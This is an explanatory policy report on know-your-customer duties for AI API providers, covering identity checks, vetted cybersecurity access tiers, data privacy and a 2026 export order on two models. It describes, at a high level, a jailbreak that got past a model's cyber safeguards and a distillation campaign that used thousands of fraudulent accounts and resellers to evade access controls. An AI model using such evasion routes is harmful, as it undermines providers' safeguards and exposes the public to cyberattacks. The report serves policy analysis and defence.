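# Know-your-customer duties for AI API providers and the privacy of customer data

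## Who the customers of an AI API are and what it means to know them

An application programming interface (API) lets one company's software send requests to another company's software and receive answers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers of large AI models sell access to their models this way, usually charging more the more text the model reads and writes. Many of their customers are businesses that build and sell products that use the model. A know-your-customer (KYC) duty would require these AI API providers to find out who their customers are. Broader versions would also require providers to ask what customers want the model for, monitor how they use it and report some of what they find to the authorities.

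The idea of knowing your customer comes from banking, where customers hand over money. It only partly fits an AI API, whose customers hand over text that often belongs to somebody else.

### The path of a request

Suppose a six-person company sells a web app that checks program code for security holes. Its clients are mostly online shops. A developer at one of the shops pastes in the code behind the shop's website, and the app returns a list of holes with suggested fixes. The company has no AI model of its own, so its server adds the company's instructions to the shop's code and sends both to an AI API provider, along with a secret key that ties the request to the company's account. The provider's model writes an answer, the provider returns it to the company's server, and the app shows it to the developer.

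The shop has agreed to the software company's terms, and the software company has agreed to the provider's. The developer at the shop is the end user, who usually has no contract with the provider and may not know which provider it is. The software company can see who logged in, what they pasted and what came back. The provider can see the code, the instructions and the answer, and it knows whose account to charge. But every request reaches it from the software company's server, so it cannot reliably tell one shop from another unless the company adds something to identify the shop. The provider's customer is the six-person software company, and a provider that knows its customer fully may still know nothing about the developer.

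Providers have built ways for customers to share a little of what they know about their end users. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a string that stands for one end user. The customer makes it by hashing a username or email address, which means running it through a function that always turns the same input into the same scrambled output. OpenAI can use the string to block one misbehaving end user without blocking the rest of the customer's organisation. Hashing only partly protects the end user's identity, because anyone who has the email address and knows the function can repeat the calculation and look for a match.

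Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a fuller version, *User Profiles*, which lets a customer register each end user and identify the right one on every request. *Create User Profile* lists fields that include a country, a hashed email address, the type of entity and its sign-up date. A profile can also represent a company to which the customer resells access. All of these details are optional, and Anthropic does not verify what the customer enters. However, the customer can send the end user a link to Anthropic's verification portal, so checks can extend beyond the account holder to the end user when Anthropic wants them to.

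### When a reseller stands in between

The software company may prefer to buy the model through a reseller, the cloud platform that already hosts its website. The reseller then manages the company's account and bills it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all resell Claude, but they differ in who can read customers' prompts.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each model developer's software into accounts that AWS alone owns and runs, so the developer cannot see logs, prompts or responses. Anthropic makes human review of content a condition of access to Claude Fable 5 and its successors. AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS does this review and that the content does not go to Anthropic. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* specifies that, for Fable 5 and 5.1, the reviewers may look at traffic that an automated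 check has flagged.

Microsoft's arrangement is nearly the reverse. The software company would log in with Microsoft credentials and pay through its Azure account, but Microsoft names Anthropic as the company that runs the model and processes the data. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* offers a choice between Azure's machines and Anthropic's own for some models, and Anthropic operates the service on both. The most capable models, Fable and Mythos, run only on Anthropic's machines. Microsoft is the processor for other companies' models that it hosts itself.

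As of August 2026, Google Cloud logged all prompts and responses for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and ran its own tools on them. Anthropic's commercial terms also applied to the customer, who had to agree to share the prompts and responses with Anthropic to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

So the same shop's code, sent to the same model, could be held by Amazon alone, by Anthropic, or by both Google and Anthropic. A law that places KYC duties on "the provider" has to specify which company it means, because the company that holds the billing details may not hold the prompts.

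### Four kinds of data

Account data shows who the customer is and how it pays. Here, it consists of the company's name, its founders and a bank card. Metadata records when the company used the model, how much and from where. Customer content is the prompts, files and responses, which here are the shops' code and the list of vulnerabilities in it. Safety signals are the short outputs of monitoring, such as a category of harm and a score.

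Some providers already handle content differently from other data. When Claude runs on Azure's machines, Anthropic keeps prompts and responses there but stores classifier scores, identifiers, usage and billing data on its own systems. A classifier is a program that labels a text with a type of harm and a level of confidence. In June 2026, the terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allowed AWS to share classifier metrics with model developers, but not the content.

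A safety signal reveals much less than the text behind it, but a machine has to read the text to produce it. Sharing only the signal therefore helps customers who worry about curious employees or a leak a good deal, but does very little for those who object to any reading of their content for this purpose.

Data-protection law adds two roles: the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. Anthropic's *Subprocessor List* describes the company as a processor for personal data it receives through enterprise customers, so the controller is the software company or the shop.

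### The six duties

The banking model goes back to the US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a US Treasury bureau, administers the Act. According to FinCEN's *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*, the Act required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, identify the people making them and keep records. A later law required reports of suspicious activity, and the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 strengthened customer identification after the September 11 attacks.

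A rule that FinCEN issued in 2016 sets out most of what banks must now do to know their customers. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* lists four requirements: identify and verify customers, identify and verify the people who own or control a company, understand the purpose of the relationship, and monitor it to report suspicious transactions. The second requirement covers anyone who owns 25 percent or more of the company, plus one person who runs it. Under FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), the bank collects each person's name, date of birth, address and government identification number. It may accept a photocopied passport, and it may rely on what the company's representative tells it about ownership unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on that information. Since February 2026, banks no longer have to repeat these checks each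 time an existing client opens another account.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) applies a similar list to companies that rent out computing power. For an AI API, the list divides into six duties.

| Duty | What a bank does | What a provider might do with the code-checking company | Does it touch customer content? |
|---|---|---|---|
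| Identify | Takes the names and details of the client and its owners | Asks for the company's registered name and its founders' names | No |
| Verify | Checks a document or compares the details with other records | Compares a founder's passport with a live photograph, or looks the company up in a business register | No |
| Assess purpose | Asks what the account is for and draws up a risk profile | Asks why the company needs a model that finds security holes, and who its clients are | Rarely |
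| Monitor | Watches for transactions that do not fit the profile | Runs classifiers over the requests, or watches only their number and origin | Yes with classifiers, no with counts |
| Keep records | Files the evidence of its checks and a trail of transactions | Stores the results of its checks, usage logs and perhaps prompts | Only if the records include prompts |
| Report | Sends suspicious activity reports to the government | Tells an authority about a suspected attack | Only if the report quotes or describes it |

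A legislature could impose almost any of the six duties in this table without the others. The provider could monitor the six-person company without knowing its name, because it can cut the company off by disabling its secret key. It could keep copies of both founders' passports without ever reading a prompt, or ask what the company uses the API for without requesting a passport. A record-keeping duty might only set how long the provider must store the usage logs it already uses for billing. Verification depends most on the other duties because it requires a claim to check, though that claim could be just the name on the payment card.

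Reporting is also a separate duty. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) treats it as distinct from record keeping: a company can hold records for years and release them only in response to a warrant or another legal demand. A company can also report a single item without first assessing anyone's purpose. When Bedrock's automated checks find apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, AWS may report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material. A statement of support for "KYC" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which of the six duties it includes.

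### The reasons for wanting it

Anthropic began requiring identity documents for some uses of Claude in 2026. According to TechRadar, the company said it did so to "prevent abuse, enforce our usage policies, and comply with legal obligations".

One risk is cyberattack, because the ability that helps the six-person company fix a website would also help a thief break into it. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, contrasts a genuine security firm testing a bank with an unknown entity in North Korea. Biological misuse raises the same problem, since the knowledge that serves medical research might also help someone make a weapon. Sanctions are a simpler matter, because a company needs a customer's name to check it against government lists, such as the US lists of blocked persons and restricted companies that Egan and Heim cite.

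Another worry is copying, or "distillation", in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Didit, which sells identity checks, reports in its post *KYC in the LLM Era* that Anthropic announced in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw 16 million exchanges from Claude. The last worry is the repeat offender, who loses an account and opens another. Okta, a security company, describes unofficial resellers that spread their traffic over several providers' models so that a closed account hardly interrupts business. Their customers can also hide behind the reseller's internet address.

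These worries call for different duties. Sanctions screening requires customers' names but not their prompts. Copying on that scale can show up in the number and timing of requests across accounts, and stopping repeat offenders depends on verification that is hard to fool. When a properly identified scientist starts asking for something dangerous, the danger appears only in the content of the prompts.

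### Companies that rent out chips

Some of the most detailed proposals for KYC in AI concern compute providers, which rent out the specialised chips on which customers can train or run models. KYC for these providers is meant to reveal who might be building a powerful model, whereas KYC for an API concerns people who use a model that somebody else has already built.

The two sellers can therefore see different things. A compute provider charges by the hour, so it can work out from its billing records how much computation a customer has bought, and Egan and Heim conclude that it would not need the customer's code or data to carry out their scheme. Heim and colleagues think a compute provider could probably also tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one. It could not see finer details, such as which data went into the training, without direct access to the customer's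 code and data. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider.

The claim that KYC can do without the customer's data rests on what a compute provider can learn from chip-hours, and an API provider has no equivalent measure for judging whether a request is dangerous. The model has to process the prompt to answer it, so the content already passes through the provider's or the reseller's machines. The methods for identifying and verifying customers carry over to APIs fairly well, but the methods for monitoring them do not. The scale also differs, because Egan and Heim expected their threshold to catch only a small number of customers, whereas an API is open to firms as small as the one in the example. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out chips and also sell model access, so a customer who buys both from one of them could meet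 both kinds of check.

### Two separate costs to privacy

An identity check collects personal data that the provider did not have before. Okta notes that in April 2026 Anthropic said it would ask some new account holders for a government identity document and a live selfie, using the verification company Persona. For the six-person company, the risk is that its founders' documents will be stolen or reused.

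Monitoring exposes data that the customer considers its own. In the example, some of that data belongs to the shops, which would especially not want a stranger to read about their unrepaired security holes. Stricter passport checks on the founders do not protect that code. The passports need their own safeguards, because a promise never to store prompts does not cover them.

The privacy risks of holding identity data and conversations are greater when a provider has both and can connect them. BlueDot Impact gives the example of someone confiding in an AI model as if it were a therapist, with a verified identity attached to the conversation. It adds that such conversations hardly need a model with dangerous abilities, which is an argument for limiting the strictest checks to the models and functions that have them. On an API, the connection is weaker at first because the passport belongs to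 the customer company's founder, while the conversation belongs to an end user. It becomes stronger if the customer registers its end users by name or sends them to the provider's verification portal.

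## Checking a customer's identity and purpose

OpenAI and Anthropic check the identity of some of their customers. Both also relax their safeguards for security professionals who can show what work they do and for whom. The identity check is mostly automated and takes a few minutes. The check on purpose can take weeks because it relies on evidence such as professional certificates, test reports and client references.

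### The steps of an identity check

Suppose a founder of the six-person code-checking company tries to use a restricted feature of Claude and sees a prompt to prove who she is. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, she needs a physical passport, driver's licence or national identity card, and a phone with a camera for a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, screenshots, scans or digital documents, such as a driver's licence stored on a phone.

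The prompt takes the applicant to Persona, which OpenAI also uses. In OpenAI's version, according to ax Inc.'s walkthrough *OpenAI API Organization Authentication*, the applicant first consents to the processing of biometric information. She then picks a country and a type of document, photographs the document and lets the camera scan her face.

The software now has to use scores to judge whether the document is genuine and whether the face belongs to it. Biometric Update's *New OCR Studio KYC product aims to put humans in control* describes another vendor's product, which gives a confidence value for every character it reads, runs separate tests for digital editing and for a swapped portrait, and reports the face match as a degree of similarity. Someone has to choose the passing score. Setting it too high turns away honest people whose faces have changed since the photograph, while setting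 it too low lets in people who resemble the owner of a stolen passport.

Persona keeps the images, and Anthropic does not copy them to its own systems. Anthropic's staff can open them through Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic is the data controller, so it decides how Persona may use the images and how long Persona keeps them, although its help page does not say how long that is. Persona's contract allows it to use the images only to verify people and prevent fraud.

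If the check fails, the founder can try again several times and then ask Anthropic's staff to review her case. Anthropic says most failures come from poor photographs. OpenAI is stricter. According to its *API Organization Verification*, nobody can manually override a result or give further details about it, and whether she can try again depends on the product she is applying for, but she keeps the access she already had.

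Anthropic asks a company for its legal name, address and registration number, along with the identity document of the person applying. OpenAI may also want a tax number, official business documents and proof that the applicant can act for the company. It may ask what the company does or plans to do with the models, so the check covers purpose as well as identity. It may then compare the answers with business registers or tax records and screen the company for risk.

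### What a pass shows

Passing an identity check is good evidence that a real document carries a certain name and that a living person who looked like its photograph controlled the account on that day. For a company, it also shows that the business is registered. This gives investigators somebody to look for if the account later causes harm. It also makes a second account harder to get, because OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation.

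The identity check doesn't reveal the founder's motives, since criminals can have passports too. It also doesn't establish who will use the account next month, because anyone who copies her company's secret key can send requests in the company's name. The provider still knows nothing about the developers at the online shops.

Passing an identity check can still hurt a customer, because an identity document shows the holder's age and the country that issued it. In an earlier version of its help page, Anthropic listed use by under-18s and sign-up from an unsupported location among its reasons for banning accounts.

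### Which customers face a check

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a status called Verified Organization, which API customers needed to use its most advanced models. Business Standard (2025) reported that, at first, an organisation had to provide a government identity document from a supported country, each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and eligibility was not guaranteed. OpenAI may now require a business check, an identity check or both before a customer can use certain products, features, models or programmes.

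Anthropic followed with identity checks in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026) called Claude the first major AI chatbot to have such checks. That is correct for chatbots, but OpenAI had already been checking API organisations for a year. Anthropic's first instructions covered only individuals, and it added the business check later.

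In June 2026 Anthropic changed its privacy policy. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* dates the new text to June 8, effective July 8. The policy added a category called "Verification Data", which Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* lists as the image of the document, the details printed on it, a photograph or video of the person, a template of their facial geometry, and the result of the check. The checks had started two months earlier, so the change mainly told consumers what Anthropic might collect from them, although much of the press coverage treated it as the start of compulsory identification.

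The change applies only to the Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* excludes the Team and Enterprise plans and the developer platform through which companies use the API. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), Anthropic spokesman Michael Aciman said the change concerned a small group of flagged accounts, whose owners could use the check to appeal instead of facing suspension. In *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, Techzine speculated that Anthropic was also responding to the June 2026 order that shut foreign users out of its best models.

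API and business customers still face checks. Anthropic's help page has instructions for organisations and says that a prompt may appear when a customer opens certain capabilities or during routine checks on the platform. That is much broader than the flagged accounts Aciman mentioned. Every organisation that applies for Anthropic's cybersecurity programme must also complete verification. But neither company demands a passport from every API customer, and a business that wants only the ordinary models can usually buy access without one.

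### Vetted access

Vetted access adds due diligence to the identity check. The provider asks what the customer does and opens a capability only if it is satisfied with the answer. Anthropic's first version had no application form; the company chose the customers itself, so it knew who they were. In April 2026 it announced that it would not put a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly all human experts. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners that received the model, among them Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

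Choosing customers one at a time becomes impractical as their number grows. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that in August, companies on its Enterprise plans could run the newer Mythos 5 inside a product that scans their code and suggests patches. On October 6, Anthropic opened a wider programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos models, and the Glasswing members moved to the highest tier. Within six months, access had spread from about 50 selected organisations to individual researchers who could pass an identity check and describe their security work.

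OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI added higher tiers for people willing to prove that they were defenders. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) dates its present tiers, Blue and Red, to August 10.

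The table gives the terms in force in early December 2026, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and the Daybreak pages of OpenAI.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it is for | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming security holes | Identity or business check, description of the work, secure accounts |
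| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and the tools for them | The same, plus a record of testing work and stricter security |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | The same, plus authority to test such systems and tasks that Red Team Access cannot cover |
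| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Code review, analysing malicious software, responding to attacks | Identity or business check and intended use; individuals also need a physical security key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security tests and controlled research | Separate approval and single sign-on |

Anthropic's Red Team tier has the most detailed published evidence requirements. An established testing firm can qualify with one item in its own name, such as a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, or a recognised testing accreditation. A small firm without such an item must have a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two or more testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past twelve months. A company's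 in-house team must document the company's security programme and give the team's name, leader and approximate size. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up itself, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. It aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though demand has slowed Red Team responses. Specialized applications, which the US government helps review, have no target time.

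OpenAI's procedure for companies is similar. *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* starts with a form, after which Persona emails the company's contact to carry out a "Know Your Business" check. OpenAI then decides whether the company is suitable and which tier it can have. Access is off by default, so an administrator at the company has to turn it on for particular people or projects. Anthropic and OpenAI treat their strongest general models differently. Anthropic includes Mythos even in the tier open to individuals, with safeguards set to match the tier. OpenAI keeps the standard cyber safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra unless the customer has Daybreak Red, which individuals cannot apply for.

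Providers approve a customer's purpose as well as the customer. Anthropic's programme allows a company to work on its own systems, but the company needs separate approval to serve clients. The six-person company could keep listing security holes in the shops' code without joining, because ordinary code review needs no special access. If it wanted its app to confirm that attackers could use a hole, and Claude blocked the attempt, it would have to join the Defense tier and then apply again for the app. Anthropic accepts such applications only for products whose users can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. OpenAI does not allow Daybreak in customers' products and refers companies that want this to a separate partner programme.

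This leaves the provider with a lot of discretion. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees activity that breaks its policies, and a purchase from OpenAI does not guarantee approval. A provider's mistakes can also harm people who did nothing wrong. After finding a fault in its own verification process, OpenAI removed the affected individuals' access to Daybreak Blue, apologised and told them to apply again, without promising to restore it.

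Because these programmes are narrow, they have some support from people who oppose broader duties. The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* is sceptical of KYC mandates for AI but allows that they may make sense for early access to the most advanced systems. One practical concern it raises about going further is that some companies might avoid security work if ordinary work in the field brought extra scrutiny.

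### Two senders of the same prompt

A security tester employed by a hospital and a ransomware crew targeting the same hospital could send a model the same prompt. The prompt names the software on a patient-records server, mentions a published flaw and asks for a working demonstration that the flaw would let an outsider in. The tester needs the demonstration to persuade the hospital's managers to take the server down for a night and repair it, while the crew wants to use it to break in, lock up the hospital's files and demand money to release them.

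If a hospital and a group of attackers send the same prompt about a security flaw, a classifier that reads only the prompt has to give both requests the same score. If the provider refuses both, the hospital may leave the flaw unfixed, but if it answers both, it helps the attackers. Reading the prompt more carefully does not solve this problem, because the requests differ only in who is asking.

A hypothetical example shows how much knowing the customer can help. Suppose 2,000 people send this prompt, of whom 100 are criminals (one in 20) and 1,900 are honest testers. If the provider checks identity, suppose 1,710 of the testers (90 percent) pass, along with 45 of the criminals, who use their own papers or someone else's. Criminals are then 45 of the 1,755 people who pass, or one in 39. If the provider instead demands proof of real testing work, and the same 1,710 testers pass but only 5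 criminals do, criminals are 5 of 1,715, or one in 343.

The gain depends entirely on how much more often testers pass than criminals do. An identity check alone separates the two groups only to the extent that criminals fear leaving a name or can't get usable papers. Evidence of work separates them better, because a criminal group would need a business with a history, certified staff and a client who will vouch for it, and each of these takes time or leaves traces. In both versions, 190 honest testers are turned away. Small firms and people working alone are probably overrepresented among them because they have the least paperwork.

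Neither check establishes that the server in the prompt belongs to the hospital. Anthropic relies on the applicant's confirmation that someone authorises each test, and a vetted tester could still attack somebody else's machine. If that happened, the provider would know whom to pursue.

For some requests, the customer's identity makes no difference. Anthropic would refuse a request for the ransomware itself from either the crew or the hospital's tester. Its safeguards team told one applicant, in a letter published by Fintable (2026), that requests for ransomware development stay blocked whatever the customer's standing in the programme. Cycode, a security company that joined the programme under its earlier terms, writes that Anthropic always blocks work with almost no legitimate defensive use but can adjust the safeguards for dual-use work. The current terms also rule out extortion, denial-of-service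 attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent, in every tier. Anybody, on the other hand, can ask for help patching a known flaw. Knowing the customer changes the answer only for requests between these extremes, such as the one about the patient-records server.

### False accounts, stolen keys and resellers

The largest published case of false accounts is the copying campaign that Anthropic reported in February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million of the campaign's 16 million exchanges to the Chinese laboratory MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell commercial access in China, so the laboratories used resellers with large pools of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

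The 16 million exchanges were spread over about 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each, which would not look odd for a working developer. Anthropic detected the pattern only by comparing accounts. It found identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and prompts repeated thousands of times with slight variations. Technical details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic therefore identified these customers by monitoring their use, after failing to identify them at sign-up.

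Anthropic began asking for passports only after the campaign came to light, so the case does not show whether a passport check would have stopped it. Finding documents and live faces for 24,000 accounts would surely have been expensive for the resellers. They could have used fewer, busier accounts, but those are easier to spot by volume. Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, the routes that fraudsters had used most. The abuse of security research programmes is a warning for vetted access, because the programmes most useful to honest testers also attract impostors.

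Someone with a stolen key doesn't have to fool the identity check, because the real customer has already passed it. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes proving who somebody is once from protecting the account at every later login. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to sign in using a physical security key, from which a thief cannot copy the credential. By default, companies that want to use its GPT-6 Cyber model through the API must also send their requests from approved internet addresses.

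Anthropic also restricts API keys. Defense Access currently allows only keys that expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will not allow API keys at all. Customers will have to use short-lived credentials that their own systems request when needed. The two higher tiers already require customers to turn API keys off. These rules protect both customers and the public, and because they require no further personal data, they are among the least intrusive measures in either programme.

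Legitimate resellers pose a different problem because the cloud platform may be the only company that has dealt with the customer. Anthropic and OpenAI now mostly decide for themselves who gets vetted access. A company that uses Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft links its cloud account to Anthropic's verification portal and applies there. OpenAI also requires its own approval for Daybreak on Amazon's Bedrock. Ordinary access still depends on what the reseller knows about the customer.

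End users are the hardest to identify. The hashed identifiers that OpenAI recommends work only if the customer assigns them honestly, and an end user who signs up again with another email address gets a new one. A dishonest customer could invent as many end users as it liked, so these identifiers give little protection when the customer itself is misusing the service. This makes the bans on unapproved resale in both cyber programmes easier to understand, since without them one vetted account could serve thousands of unknown people.

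OpenAI tells applicants in *Request Daybreak Access* that its vetting measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work together with the safeguards on its models.

### What identity checks cost in privacy

Passports and face scans are attractive to thieves, and people cannot change them as easily as a password. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that an intruder had broken into one of its customer-service vendors and that photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users might have leaked. The vendor had the photographs because it handled appeals over users' ages. Appeals protect customers, but they also give a company a reason to keep the documents after the check is over. Anthropic has access to the images at Persona so that it can handle appeals.

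Reports from February 2026 about Persona itself describe a less serious problem. According to longform.social, security researchers found 53 megabytes of Persona's source code open to the public on a server for government customers. They also traced a Persona web address with "openai-watchlistdb" in its name back to November 2023, well before OpenAI announced its checks. The name suggests screening against lists of people, but that is weak evidence of what the system does. The episode is relevant to how carefully Persona publishes its software, but it does not show that anyone's documents leaked.

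Identity checks also shut some people out. OpenAI and Anthropic both reject temporary paper documents and expired ones, and OpenAI accepts identity documents only from the countries and territories it supports. *Organization Verification Policy*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, asks whether a Russian passport would count and whether it would disqualify its holder even abroad. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a developer working alone reported that a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese did not match an account in English, and that the system then locked before the developer could try a passport. These individual complaints don't show how often honest people fail the checks. They do show why OpenAI's rule against overriding results by hand matters, because an applicant may have nobody who can correct the machine's error.

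A provider could collect less data, for example by running the document and face checks on the applicant's own device and sending out only the result. OCR Studio says its product can run this way, or inside the provider's own systems, without sending images to outside servers. But a dishonest applicant could alter the software on their own device, so the provider needs some assurance that this hasn't happened.

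Another possibility is a digital credential that proves one fact and keeps the rest hidden. Imagine that a certification body issues one to the hospital's tester:

1. The body lists facts about her, such as her name, her date of birth and her testing certificate. It combines each fact with its own random number, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes.
2. She keeps the facts and the random numbers on her phone.
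3. To prove that she holds the certificate, she sends the AI provider the signed list, that one fact and its random number.
4. The provider hashes the fact with the number, finds the result on the list and checks the signature.

The provider learns that the certification body vouches for her testing certificate, but does not learn her name. It cannot find the name by guessing, as it could with a plainly hashed email address, because it lacks the random number. But if she shows the same signed list to several companies, they can compare the lists and recognise her. More advanced credentials prevent this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that she holds a validly signed list containing the fact, without revealing the list.

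A provider can still ban a customer who stays anonymous in this way, because the credential can generate a pseudonym for the provider to block. The pseudonym stays the same whenever she deals with that provider and differs at every other. Sanctions screening is harder because it requires a name, but the body that issues the credential could do the screening and certify the result. The issuer would also hold the name if a court later demanded it. This moves some trust from the AI provider to the issuer, and the scheme can be no more reliable than the issuer's own checks.

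Such a credential would prove most of what a provider needs to know about the hospital's tester as an individual, namely that she is an adult, is qualified and has not been banned before. It would not prove that the hospital had authorised the test unless the hospital issued its own credential. She could not currently use one to pass OpenAI's or Anthropic's identity check, because both companies require a physical document.

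## Laws and orders that require providers to know their customers

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves which customers to check and what to ask them. A government can instead order companies to identify their customers, as India did for cloud and VPN companies in 2022. It can also impose a rule that a company cannot follow without knowing who its customers are, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone.

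### The order of June 12

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive work. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials two days after the release. Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get around the safeguards, a practice called jailbreaking, and obtain information about cyberattacks that should have been withheld.

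On June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses these letters to tell individual companies that they need a licence for a particular export. The letters take effect at once, without public consultation. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic gave foreign nationals access to either of two models without a licence.

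The order also covered "deemed exports". US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore shut out Canadian programmers in Seattle as well as those in Toronto, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither provision is about identifying customers. Lutnick's order applied to foreigners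 from every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented for a control on these grounds.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, announced that both models were going offline for all customers. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

### Two accounts of the reason

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary, but officials gave reasons afterwards. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

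The government and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an official who said the administration had spent hours that Friday trying to get the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and described the threat only as one to national security. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complains that the company did not take the request seriously enough, while a source close to Anthropic says its executives were in touch within 15 minutes. These accounts are partly compatible, since the two sides could have talked for hours without the government showing Anthropic its evidence.

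Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is much milder. It said the method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026) adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

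If those tests are right, the order denied foreigners very little that they could not already get elsewhere, at least through this jailbreak. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and its tests covered only what Amazon's researchers had reported, while somebody else might have pushed the same method further. The government's evidence would help settle this, but officials have described it only in general terms. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested "on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he pointed to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that makes such assessments, and said other departments had not reviewed the order. Anthropic reports that researchers from the same centre tested Fable 5's safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

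A ban based on nationality is also an odd response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the jailbreak too. As a possible explanation, Nolan mentions Semafor's report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used it. Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised it with the company.

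### What Anthropic would have had to know

Anthropic would have had to sort its users by legal status to keep the models running for everyone else. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter relied on the export regulations' broad definition of a foreign person, which also includes organisations not incorporated in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* lists US citizens, permanent residents (green card holders) and people with protected status, such as refugees, as exempt.

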